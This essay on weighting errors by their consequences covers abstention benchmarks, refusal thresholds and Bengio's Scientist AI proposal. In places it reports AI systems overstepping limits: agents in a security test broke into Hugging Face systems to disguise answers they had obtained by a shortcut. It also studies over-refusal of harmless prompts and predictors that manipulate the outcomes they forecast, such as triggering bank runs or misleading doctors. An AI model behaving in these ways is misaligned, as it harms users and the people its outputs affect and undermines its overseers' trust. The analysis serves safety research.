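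A weighted evaluation is useful whatever the threshold is. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) grade an agent by its average penalty score with k = 1, which they call the "IDK score". Suppose one agent gets 5 of 100 calls wrong, all of them document edits, and another gets 1 wrong, a permanent deletion. The first scores 0.90 and the second 0.98. But if each wrong edit has a loss of 4 and the wrong deletion has a loss of 100, the first agent's total loss is 20 and the second's is 100. Broecker and colleagues say that users can change the penalty, but it would have to differ by tool to rank these two agents correctly.

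They also built a filter that has the agent write the same call several times and withholds it if the versions vary too much. They set its threshold to maximise the score on training data. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter raised the score from 0.34 to 0.54 on one large test set and from 0.71 to 0.74 on simple Python functions. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because a group of repeated calls counts as correct only if every call is correct, and a group that varies is more likely to contain an error.

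Training on the consequences of actions can teach an agent to take precautions, such as listing a folder's contents before deleting it. A gate evaluates only the call that the agent proposes, so it can block the deletion of the wrong folder but can't propose listing the contents first. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents to plan, check for danger where needed, and then either call a tool or refuse. A language model compares four attempts at each task in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate attempt in each pair. An attempt's reward depends mainly on how many comparisons it wins.

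The method cut one model's score for carrying out harmful tasks from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4, which had been refusing too many harmless tasks, completed more of them after training but became somewhat less safe. The reward depends on how the attempts rank, not on how much harm they do, so an attempt that beats another by avoiding a badly formatted date gains as much as one that wins by avoiding wiping a disk. The method doesn't specify how much worse one error is than another, so users who weigh errors differently have no setting to adjust.

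*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a reward that comes closer to a stated cost because it discourages an agent from turning to a risky tool too early. However, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can make an agent avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help. The same problem appeared in training models to abstain. An agent that avoids every tool would also skip the quick listing that makes a deletion safe, so a developer could start with a small penalty and raise it later.

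## Who sets the costs, and what to do when they are unknown

The losses of 4 for a wrong document edit and 100 for a wrong bank transfer were only illustrations. A developer using a consequence-weighted loss needs real numbers. The triage experiments showed that a language model given no costs still makes decisions that imply some, so leaving them out doesn't avoid the problem. Fine-tuning can teach a model to point out that a cost is missing, but someone must then supply it.

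### Harm estimates for 15,000 questions

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to estimate how bad a wrong answer would be for each of 15,000 questions. Half the questions come from 17 existing datasets in areas such as medicine, law and coding, and have answers that a developer can check. The other half have no proper answer, for example because a fact is missing or a premise is false, so a model should decline them or ask for clarification.

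Comparing harms is easier than putting a number on one. Lei and colleagues therefore showed the judges four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would do the most harm, and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on it. They built 18,750 of these sets. Two models judged each set, and others also judged it when the first two disagreed.

A Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into a scale. It gives each question i a value ηᵢ, chosen so that the odds of a judge rating i as more harmful than j are about exp(ηᵢ − ηⱼ). The cost of an error on question i is

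$$L_i = 2\exp(\eta_i-\text{median}\,\eta).$$

The median cost of a wrong answer is 2, compared with a gain of 1 for a correct answer. Costs range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1. The cost is 14.6 for a question that asks for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands but gives no diagnosis, and 0.9 for one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism.

As a check on the judges, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The students' and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Lei and colleagues also shuffled the models' costs among questions from the same source 9,999 times, and the correlation never reached 0.71. The agreement therefore goes beyond a shared view that medical errors are worse than trivia errors, but the test doesn't show how closely people and models agree within a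 source.

### When to answer

Declining an unanswerable question earns 1 point. Declining an answerable one loses C points, because the user still needs an answer and has to look elsewhere. If a question is answerable and the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering is at least as good as declining when

$$p-(1-p)L\ge -C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge\frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With C = 0, this is the earlier rule for answering under a penalty. Lei and colleagues use C = 2. The table shows how confident a model should be before answering.

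| Cost of an error | C = 0 | C = 2 | C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

At C = 2, a model that knows a question is answerable should answer it whenever the error cost L is 2 or less, however unsure it is. Half of the benchmark's questions have error costs that low. If the model instead gives the question a probability a of being answerable, declining earns (1 − a) − aC on average, and the model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − a(1 + C)/(1 + L). For a question with the median error cost of 2, this threshold is 1 − a, so a model that is 70% sure the question has an answer should give one only if it is at least 30% sure of being right.

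### Why the most accurate model came fourteenth

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with a prompt that told them to decline if they lacked information or confidence. The main score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible set of responses to 1 for the best. It averages the points earned as the evaluator replaces more and more of a model's responses with refusals, starting with those the model is least confident in. In the main comparison, an answer counted as full confidence and a refusal counted as no confidence. The table shows seven of the models.

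| Model | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions but came fourteenth by UtilityAUC. More reasoning raised accuracy in all four models tested, but they also declined fewer unanswerable questions. MiMo V2.5's accuracy rose to 73.7% while its UtilityAUC fell to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna's UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to 0.732, and the other two models' scores hardly changed.

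Lei and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to different penalties for errors, but judging by their figures, those differences seem to matter little here. If every wrong answer lost 2 points, Gemini 3.6 Flash would still average 0.30 points per question and Sol only 0.06, because Sol answered 38% of the questions it should have declined. On the answerable half of the questions alone, Sol would do better unless each error lost more than about 7.9 points. Across all 20 models, the UtilityAUC ranking correlates at 0.77 with the share of unanswerable questions declined, and at only 0.18 with accuracy on the answerable ones. A company whose customers mostly ask answerable, low-stakes questions could reasonably prefer Sol.

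Telling models to consider the consequences of an error before answering did not reliably help. For three of the four models tested, this prompt gave a lower UtilityAUC than the simpler prompt about information and confidence. Lei and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty judging how serious an error would be when they are given a single question and nothing to compare it to.

### Judged severity and measured harm

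None of these costs is based on records of what happened to people. The formula also measures how consistently judges rank one harm as worse than another, which can differ from how much worse it is. Almost everyone would agree that losing $200 is worse than losing $100, so the formula could assign the larger loss 50 times the cost of the smaller one, even though it is only twice as large.

A developer could reasonably choose a different formula. For example, multiplying every difference in η by 0.5 or by 2 before taking the exponential keeps the median cost at 2 and the questions in the same order. The thresholds, at C = 2, change a great deal:

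| Published cost | Threshold with differences halved | Published threshold | Threshold with differences doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.9994 |

The correlation of 0.71 with the students' ranking would be the same for all three versions, so it can't show which one is right. Lei and colleagues varied C but not the formula for L. They found that the ranking of models changed little when C was between 0.5 and 4 but substantially from 16 upwards. They set the median at 2 because people tend to weigh a monetary loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, which is little evidence of how to weigh the harm from a wrong drug dose.

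The instructions to the judges also affect whose harm counts. One question names two women who approached a man in a bar and asks which was a prostitute, with no evidence about either. An error has a weight of 4.4, slightly less than the 4.8 for a wrong definition of hearsay. The judges may have thought mainly about the person relying on the answer, although the woman it names has more to lose.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, instead base the cost of each error on how much annotators agree about the correct label. If all ten annotators call a comment toxic, misclassifying it costs ln 11, or 2.40. If they split six to four, it costs 0.34. One classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong, but those errors made up 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most were on comments that divided the annotators. With another formula for converting the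 same votes into costs, the share was 0.9%.

They also compared costs based on a language model's confidence with costs based on human votes. The correlation was 0.09 for toxic comments and 0.25 for photographs of turkeys that might be injured. Both are far below 0.71, but these costs reflect how clear-cut a case is, not how much harm an error does. The two can differ because people may agree completely about something trivial. Kang and Mussmann also warn that a case may look ambiguous because few of the annotators belong to the group it affects. Training on the costs brought no consistent benefit on their four real datasets.

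### Protocols, prices and patients

In medicine, a clinical protocol that sets a risk threshold for treatment also implies a cost ratio, and a hospital can defend using a ratio that its profession has already debated. But a threshold may partly reflect a shortage of beds. Protocols also differ, with thresholds for offering tamoxifen ranging from 1.66% to 3%, which imply ratios from 59:1 to 32:1. Individual clinicians disagreed much more about surgery for ovarian tumours, with ratios from 19:1 to 1.5:1.

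Health economists convert different harms to a common unit, often the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year in full health. Suppose a missed emergency loses the patient 0.4 of these years on average and a needless visit costs £400. If the health service values a year at £20,000, a miss costs £8,000, or 20 times as much as a needless visit. At £30,000 a year, it costs 30 times as much. Writing out the calculation makes its assumptions easy to inspect, but one done from the health service's point of view may leave out a patient's lost wages or fear.

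A clinic could also ask patients how many needless visits they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. Flores and colleagues favour adjusting a model to this kind of human feedback over assuming one fixed standard. If the model outputs probabilities, the clinic can apply a different threshold for each patient. However, each patient's choice also affects other patients, because needless visits lengthen the queue.

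Any of these numbers can go out of date. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* calls this cost drift, a change in the costs of decisions while the data stay the same. For example, needless admissions may become less costly when a hospital opens a new ward, even though its patients have not changed.

### Acting on a range of costs

Suppose a hospital has only the clinicians' two extreme ratios for ovarian surgery, 1.5:1 and 19:1. It could average them and choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which depends only on the average cost of each error. It could choose the action whose expected cost is lowest in the worst case. Or it could minimise the largest regret under either ratio. The table gives the risk at which each method recommends the more extensive operation.

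| Method | Cost of needless surgery fixed at 1 | Cost of missed cancer fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two extremes | 0.089 | 0.26 |
| Minimise the worst expected cost | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| Minimise the worst regret | 0.089 | 0.26 |

Both columns use the same two opinions. In the first, a missed cancer costs either 1.5 or 19, and in the second, needless surgery costs either 0.67 or 0.053. Preparing for the worst case means assuming the higher cost in each column, which is 19 for a missed cancer in the first and 0.67 for needless surgery in the second. The hospital therefore has to find out which of the two harms the clinicians disagree about, as well as the range of ratios.

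To choose between models, the hospital can use the scores that average over a bounded range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues note that a clinic with a single known threshold needs the model only to put patients on the correct side of it. If the threshold could fall anywhere in a range, the model has to be calibrated throughout that range.

A developer could also build the uncertainty into the training loss. Komisarenko compared 63 losses, each matching a different probability distribution of cost ratios, on six two-class image classification tasks and under 99 assumptions about the true costs. The loss that matched the assumed costs was rarely the best, so even a developer with a good estimate of the costs has reason to try several losses on held-out cases. The most reliable loss concentrated on ratios near 1:1 and was among the ten best in 53% of comparisons. It did well except when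 one error was far more costly than the other, the case that matters most for safety.

### Capping the miss rate

A hospital that can't agree on how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm may still agree to miss no more than 5% of tumours. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes this approach, which caps the rate of the most serious errors and minimises the others. With accurate probabilities and two possible outcomes, the best rule is still a threshold on the probability of a tumour, which the hospital sets as high as the cap allows.

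A cap on the miss rate can also offer a guarantee that a threshold calculated from costs can't. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that such a threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. With a cap, the hospital checks the miss rate directly on labelled cases.

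But every cap implies a range of cost ratios. With a 5% cap, the clinic whose four equal groups of patients have risks of 0.02, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.90 can send home the first group, which has 1.4% of the emergencies, but not the second, which has 13%. It would make the same decisions at any cost ratio between about 4.6:1 and 49:1. Lei and colleagues use this equivalence in the other direction to justify C, by showing that a fixed budget for dealing with needless refusals has the same effect as a cost for each one.

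The harm ratio implied by a cap also depends on how common emergencies are. Suppose a cap leads to a threshold of 1/11 when 12% of patients have emergencies, which implies that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If the share falls to 1.2%, but sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before, the same rule still meets the cap. But the odds of an emergency in a borderline patient are now about 11 times lower, so the clinic is acting as if a miss were 112 times as bad as a false alarm.

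Capping one type of error can make the other unacceptably high. Rava and Gang (2026) show this in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* with the COMPAS data, American records used to study predictions of reoffending. When they capped one type of error at 25%, the other was well above 25%. Their solution is to set two thresholds and leave the uncertain cases between them undecided. They choose the thresholds using labelled cases held out from training, so that both error rates stay within their caps with a chosen probability.

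The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model may leave nearly everyone undecided. The guarantee also covers only the cases that receive a decision. If a clinic's rule leaves 90 of 100 emergencies undecided and misses 2 of the other 10, its miss rate counts as 20%, whatever happens to the 90. People still have to choose the 25% figure and decide the cases the rule leaves undecided.

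### When a cost grows without limit

Some harms seem too terrible to assign a number to. Under the rule for UtilityBench, a model may answer only if its chance of error is at most (1 + C)/(1 + L), which approaches zero as L grows. If L were infinite, the model could answer only if it were certain. With C at 2 and L at a million, the limit is 3 in a million, and a developer would need about a million test answers without an error to be 95% confident that the model meets it.

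In the emergency clinic, an infinite cost for a miss instead lowers the threshold to zero, so the clinic refers everyone. In both cases, the system always chooses the action that can't lead to the infinitely bad outcome. If both actions could lead to it, both expected costs are infinite and the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

A finite cost is sometimes enough to eliminate every observed miss. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) describes a controller that learns which states are unsafe from 5,792 labelled samples. As its designers raised the cost of classifying an unsafe state as safe, these misses became rarer, and none remained at 6.92, though new samples could still contain some. The designers stopped there because higher costs would have made the controller more conservative.

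The same arithmetic applies to requests whose answers someone might misuse. Suppose answering has a benefit B if the user is honest, but has a probability q of causing a disaster with harm H. The expected harm exceeds the expected benefit when q is greater than B/(B + H). If H is a billion times B, the model should refuse whenever q is above about one in a billion, which could rule out most questions about microbiology.

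Models refuse many harmless requests that look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 45% on FalseReject, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The same models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older and easier set of the same kind.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task but differed in whether the protein came from a healthy human, a dangerous microbe or a source under stricter biosecurity controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling the prompts in a set apart. Grok 4.20 was best at this but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse at it than earlier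 versions and no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

Those labels are imperfect, since one of the prompts labeled riskiest asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be part of an antidote. The researchers also work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and treat refusals as an obstacle to automated research. The results don't show that any developer overestimated the cost of a disaster. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals came from standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. A filter that reacts only to a topic would produce a similar pattern without weighing any costs.

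One reply to the problem of unlimited costs is that refusing can also do serious harm. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, a needless refusal may delay treatment, so C should grow with L. When C is a tenth of L, the threshold for answering doesn't rise above 0.90, however large L becomes. Another reply is that q should include only the risk that the answer adds. If the same information is in any textbook, refusing prevents little harm.

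A developer could instead cap the probability of a disaster and maximise the benefit within that limit. This avoids assigning the disaster an infinite loss, but confirming through testing that a system stays under a cap of one in a billion is no easier than confirming an error rate that low.

Ignoring severity is a risky alternative to estimating it. Lei and colleagues consider a system that ranks its answers only by their chance of being correct. It puts an answer with a 99% chance ahead of one with a 98% chance, even if an error in the first would be catastrophic and an error in the second harmless. They prove that the resulting loss grows without limit as the cost of the first error rises. A rough but finite estimate of that cost would be enough to reverse the order.

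## Whether consequences should enter the training of a safety-critical predictor

A developer with a good estimate of the harm from an error must still decide whether to use that estimate in training. The reasons given so far for leaving it out are practical: harms change, data are limited, and if a model gives the true probabilities, users can weigh the harms afterwards and decide just as well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues add a safety reason, because they think training a model on the effects of its outputs can give it goals that nobody intended.

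*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument mainly about systems more capable than people. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, so training that rewards results may also reward self-preservation and deception. The paper proposes Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is Bengio, applies similar reasoning to today's chatbots in *The Case for Scientist AI*. It argues that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

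Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite recent incidents, including a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents reached the public internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. They had already found a shortcut to the test's answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how to make those answers look legitimate. The agents pursued a result by harmful means, but the incident does not show which part of their training was responsible. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitating human text could explain some of the misbehaviour they describe.

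### Training towards a Bayesian posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the proposal. Developers would start with a prior distribution over causal explanations of the world, giving more weight to simpler ones, and update it on a fixed dataset. The resulting Bayesian posterior gives a probability for any statement, such as "this patient has an emergency". The training loss must reach its minimum only when the predictor gives those probabilities.

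The dataset separates facts from claims, which ordinary pretraining does not do. If a forum reply says that a patient doesn't need an ambulance, the dataset records that someone wrote this. Whether the patient needs one is a separate statement, and the predictor has to infer its probability from all the evidence.

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards or selects a predictor because of the effects of using its answers. The predictor can still forecast those effects. Developers can also add records of what happened after deployment to later training data, but they can't choose between versions by comparing what happened after each was released.

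The formal condition involves swapping futures that are equally likely given the past, such as heads and tails on a future coin toss. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favour a predictor whose forecasts make heads more likely. The condition gives no protection where no such swap exists, and only partial protection elsewhere. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, partly in response to the forecast. A predictor whose answers are unchanged by the swap could still steer the number towards 0, but it can't steer it towards 5 from both sides, because the swap turns 5 into −5.

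### A guardrail with its own threshold

Consequences enter the design through a separate guardrail. Developers define a harmful event and ask the predictor for its probability if the system releases an answer, p₁, and if it withholds the answer, p₀. The system withholds the answer when the excess log-odds of harm reach a threshold α:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

The same kind of check could apply to an agent's actions. If an agent proposes installing a software patch, Lu and Bengio would have the predictor estimate the chance that the patch interrupts an essential service or introduces a security weakness. Software would then compare the estimates with thresholds set in advance.

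Bengio and colleagues accept that people must decide which event counts as harmful and how much risk is acceptable. But a fixed threshold in log-odds doesn't correspond to any single ratio of losses. In the table, α is 0.5, the loss from the harmful event is 100 and the value of an answer is 1.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds | Guardrail's decision | Added expected loss | Better decision |
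|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Withhold | 0.1 | Release |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | Release | 5 | Withhold |

The guardrail makes the wrong decision in both cases because its decision is based on the relative increase in the odds, while the expected loss depends on the absolute increase in probability. With these losses, a developer should withhold an answer that adds more than 0.01 to the probability of harm.

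The log-odds rule has an advantage when the predictor underestimates rare harms. If the predictor gives 0.0001 and 0.0002 in the first case, both estimates are ten times too low, but the excess is still 0.69. The rule fails if the predictor misses the effect of releasing the answer and gives the same probability of harm with and without release.

Small increases can also add up. If each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, none comes near the threshold, but 500 of them would raise a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm to about 1.5%. The safety argument must therefore separately assume that the total effect of the answers stays within an acceptable limit. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is often untrue when someone is asking whether to go to hospital.

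### What the safety bound covers

Training might still produce a predictor whose errors let harmful answers past the guardrail. To bound the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. At every stage of training,

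$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are actually small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't compute either directly in practice.

They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a common cause of errors would make the share much larger. If one predictor in 1,000 fails to recognise a certain kind of manipulation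 and therefore makes all 10,000 errors, R is at least 0.001.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, since a limited model may neglect rare harms. This could happen without any hidden goal, and the errors could all be towards too little caution. To address this, the design gives questions about harm a minimum share of the training weight, though it doesn't specify the size of that share.

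The argument doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of accurate predictions, or agents built around the predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so if the data give no sign that a new drug causes heart failure, a predictor that rates the drug harmless counts as safe. The bound therefore doesn't cover ordinary diagnostic errors, which could be a hospital's main concern.

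### Fixed costs and rewards after deployment

Applying a loss table to old records differs from rewarding a model for what happens after deployment. For the earlier patient with a 12% chance of an emergency, referral has an average loss of 0.88 and staying at home has an average loss of 1.20. These losses are the same whatever the model outputs, because the outcomes of similar patients in old records are already settled.

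Now suppose the clinic rewards a deployed model for low recorded losses but learns of only half the emergencies among patients sent home. The recorded loss from sending these patients home is 0.60, so training favours sending them home. If the model's advice also persuades patients not to seek care elsewhere, the clinic might learn of only one missed emergency in ten. The recorded loss then falls to 0.12, and training rewards the persuasion even though it harms patients.

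| Training signal | Can an output change the outcome used to score it? | Are the true probabilities the only best output? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on past records | No | Yes |
| Strictly proper weighted score on past records | No | Yes |
| Decision cost on past records | No | No |
| Reward for results after deployment | Yes | Usually not |

Of these four signals, only the reward after deployment creates a direct incentive to influence events. The Scientist AI design also excludes training on decision cost, because it requires a loss that only the posterior minimizes. At a threshold of 1/11, outputs of 0.12 and 0.90 both lead to referral, so they have the same decision cost.

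A strictly proper weighted score meets that requirement, but it could violate the formal condition about swapping futures. That condition forbids giving a harmful event more training weight than a harmless one it could be swapped with. Extra weight would make the predictor more accurate about the harmful event without rewarding the predictor for causing or preventing it. The condition therefore seems stricter than the safety argument requires.

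A fixed table for a one-step decision is much less worrying than a reward for long-term results. The difference shrinks if the developer revises the table after each release and keeps whichever model produced the best results, because the developer is then selecting models by their effects.

Leaving consequences out of a predictor's training also doesn't stop a larger system built around it from pursuing goals. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a model that classifies chess moves by quality. The same model, unchanged, becomes a chess player once its outputs are treated as moves. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a system can be an agent, and they limit their safety claim to the predictor.

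### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a proper score with no cost table can reward a predictor for influencing the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys cases in which a prediction changes what it was meant to predict. For example, customers may change their finances to get a better result from a credit-risk model.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI states a probability q, the probability of a run becomes

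$$f(q)=q-1.5\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

A forecast is honest if it is still correct after publication. The honest forecasts here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the expected Brier score for these forecasts and two others.

| Stated probability | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
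| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely. With log loss, its best forecast is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. A newspaper that tried several AIs and kept the one with the best record could therefore end up with an AI that causes bank runs.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scores can reward this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score does so in some cases. For yes-or-no events, if the forecasts' influence on the outcome has a known limit, a specially designed score can keep them as close to honest as the developer likes, but it makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can keep forecasts arbitrarily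 close to honest, even if their influence is limited.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a remedy that changes the training procedure but not the score. The developer treats the outcomes of the last forecast as fixed, fits the next forecast to them, and repeats. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 0.6 settle at 0.1, and those that start above it settle at 0.9. Both results are honest, but an arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues would instead have software outside the predictor choose between honest forecasts by stated criteria, such as a lower probability of harm. The consequences then affect which forecast the system publishes, but not the predictor's training.

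Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each possible action. This removes the circularity if the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen action, but it doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with two actions, which we can think of as medical treatments. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and B for 25%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. With honest forecasts, the doctor picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the doctor picks B and the expected score improves to 0.19. No patient receives A, so the false forecast isn't discovered.

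Boeken and colleagues show that adding consequences to the reward can solve this problem. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 point if the chosen treatment works, plus 0.2 times (1 − the Brier score). An honest forecaster then earns 0.65 points on average, while the one that steers the doctor to B earns 0.41. The accuracy term must be too small to outweigh the difference between the treatments. The forecast for B can still be wrong without penalty, as long as it stays below A's.

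This shows that rewarding a predictor for consequences doesn't always make it less honest. But the reward has to match what the doctor cares about. If she also wants to avoid side effects and the reward counts only recoveries, the forecaster could again gain by misleading her. Scientist AI's designers want to avoid relying on the reward being complete and correct, especially for a system capable enough to exploit any gaps in it.

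*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes several predictors compete, which avoids both the cost table and the incentive to steer the decision-maker. The competition is zero-sum, so no predictor gains an advantage by moving the decision-maker towards an easily predicted action. In a toy environment, this training improved both forecasts and decisions, and could remove manipulation that predictors had already learned.

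### The case for training on outcomes

Training on outcomes is useful because, for many tasks, checking a result is easier than writing down every correct step. For example, a program can test whether software works even if no past record contains the best sequence of edits. An agent also puts itself in situations that fixed records may not cover. Rewarding whole attempts can teach it to take precautions.

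There is also commercial demand for systems that act. To the objection that a predictor without goals would lose out to systems that run experiments and use tools, Bengio and colleagues reply that explicit software can choose the actions while the predictor checks them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio believes newer research can turn the same predictor into a capable agent that keeps its safety guarantees.

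A predictor can be trained on outcomes without being rewarded for influencing them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) studies language models that receive strictly proper scores as rewards. In a closely related method, Future-as-Label, the model sees only evidence from before a cutoff date, and its forecasts are scored against what happened afterwards. If those events are already over when the model makes its forecasts, it can't affect them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach does not use reinforcement learning to train the predictor. But whether training rewards influence depends less on the choice of algorithm than on whether an output can change the outcome that determines its reward.

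### Tests that could decide between them

Researchers could test the safety argument by training some copies of a model with log loss, others with a fixed cost-weighted loss on the same past cases, and others with rewards for outcomes that the model can influence. They would then run all the copies in new simulations like the bank run, where a false forecast can lead to a better score or a lower cost, and measure how often each copy makes such forecasts. They would need to compare copies of similar accuracy so that they don't mistake ordinary errors for steering.

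If training with fixed weights for consequences led to no more steering than training with log loss, a clinic would have little safety reason to avoid a weighted loss. More steering would mean that the concern about learned goals applies to these weights as well as to rewards after deployment. The comparison should include rare harms, because a predictor that underestimates them could be dangerous even if it never steers.

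Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their bound by training many predictors from independent random starts, then searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on their objective and comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models, which would provide some evidence before anyone builds the full system.

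To assess the case for outcome-based training, developers would need to compare two complete agents. One would learn from the results of its actions, while the other would use fixed software to choose actions and a consequence-invariant predictor to check them. Both would need the same tools, computing budget and external safeguards. If the second completed as much useful work with fewer serious failures, developers would have less reason to accept the risks of rewarding results. If it completed much less, they would have to weigh the lost benefits against the harm it prevented.
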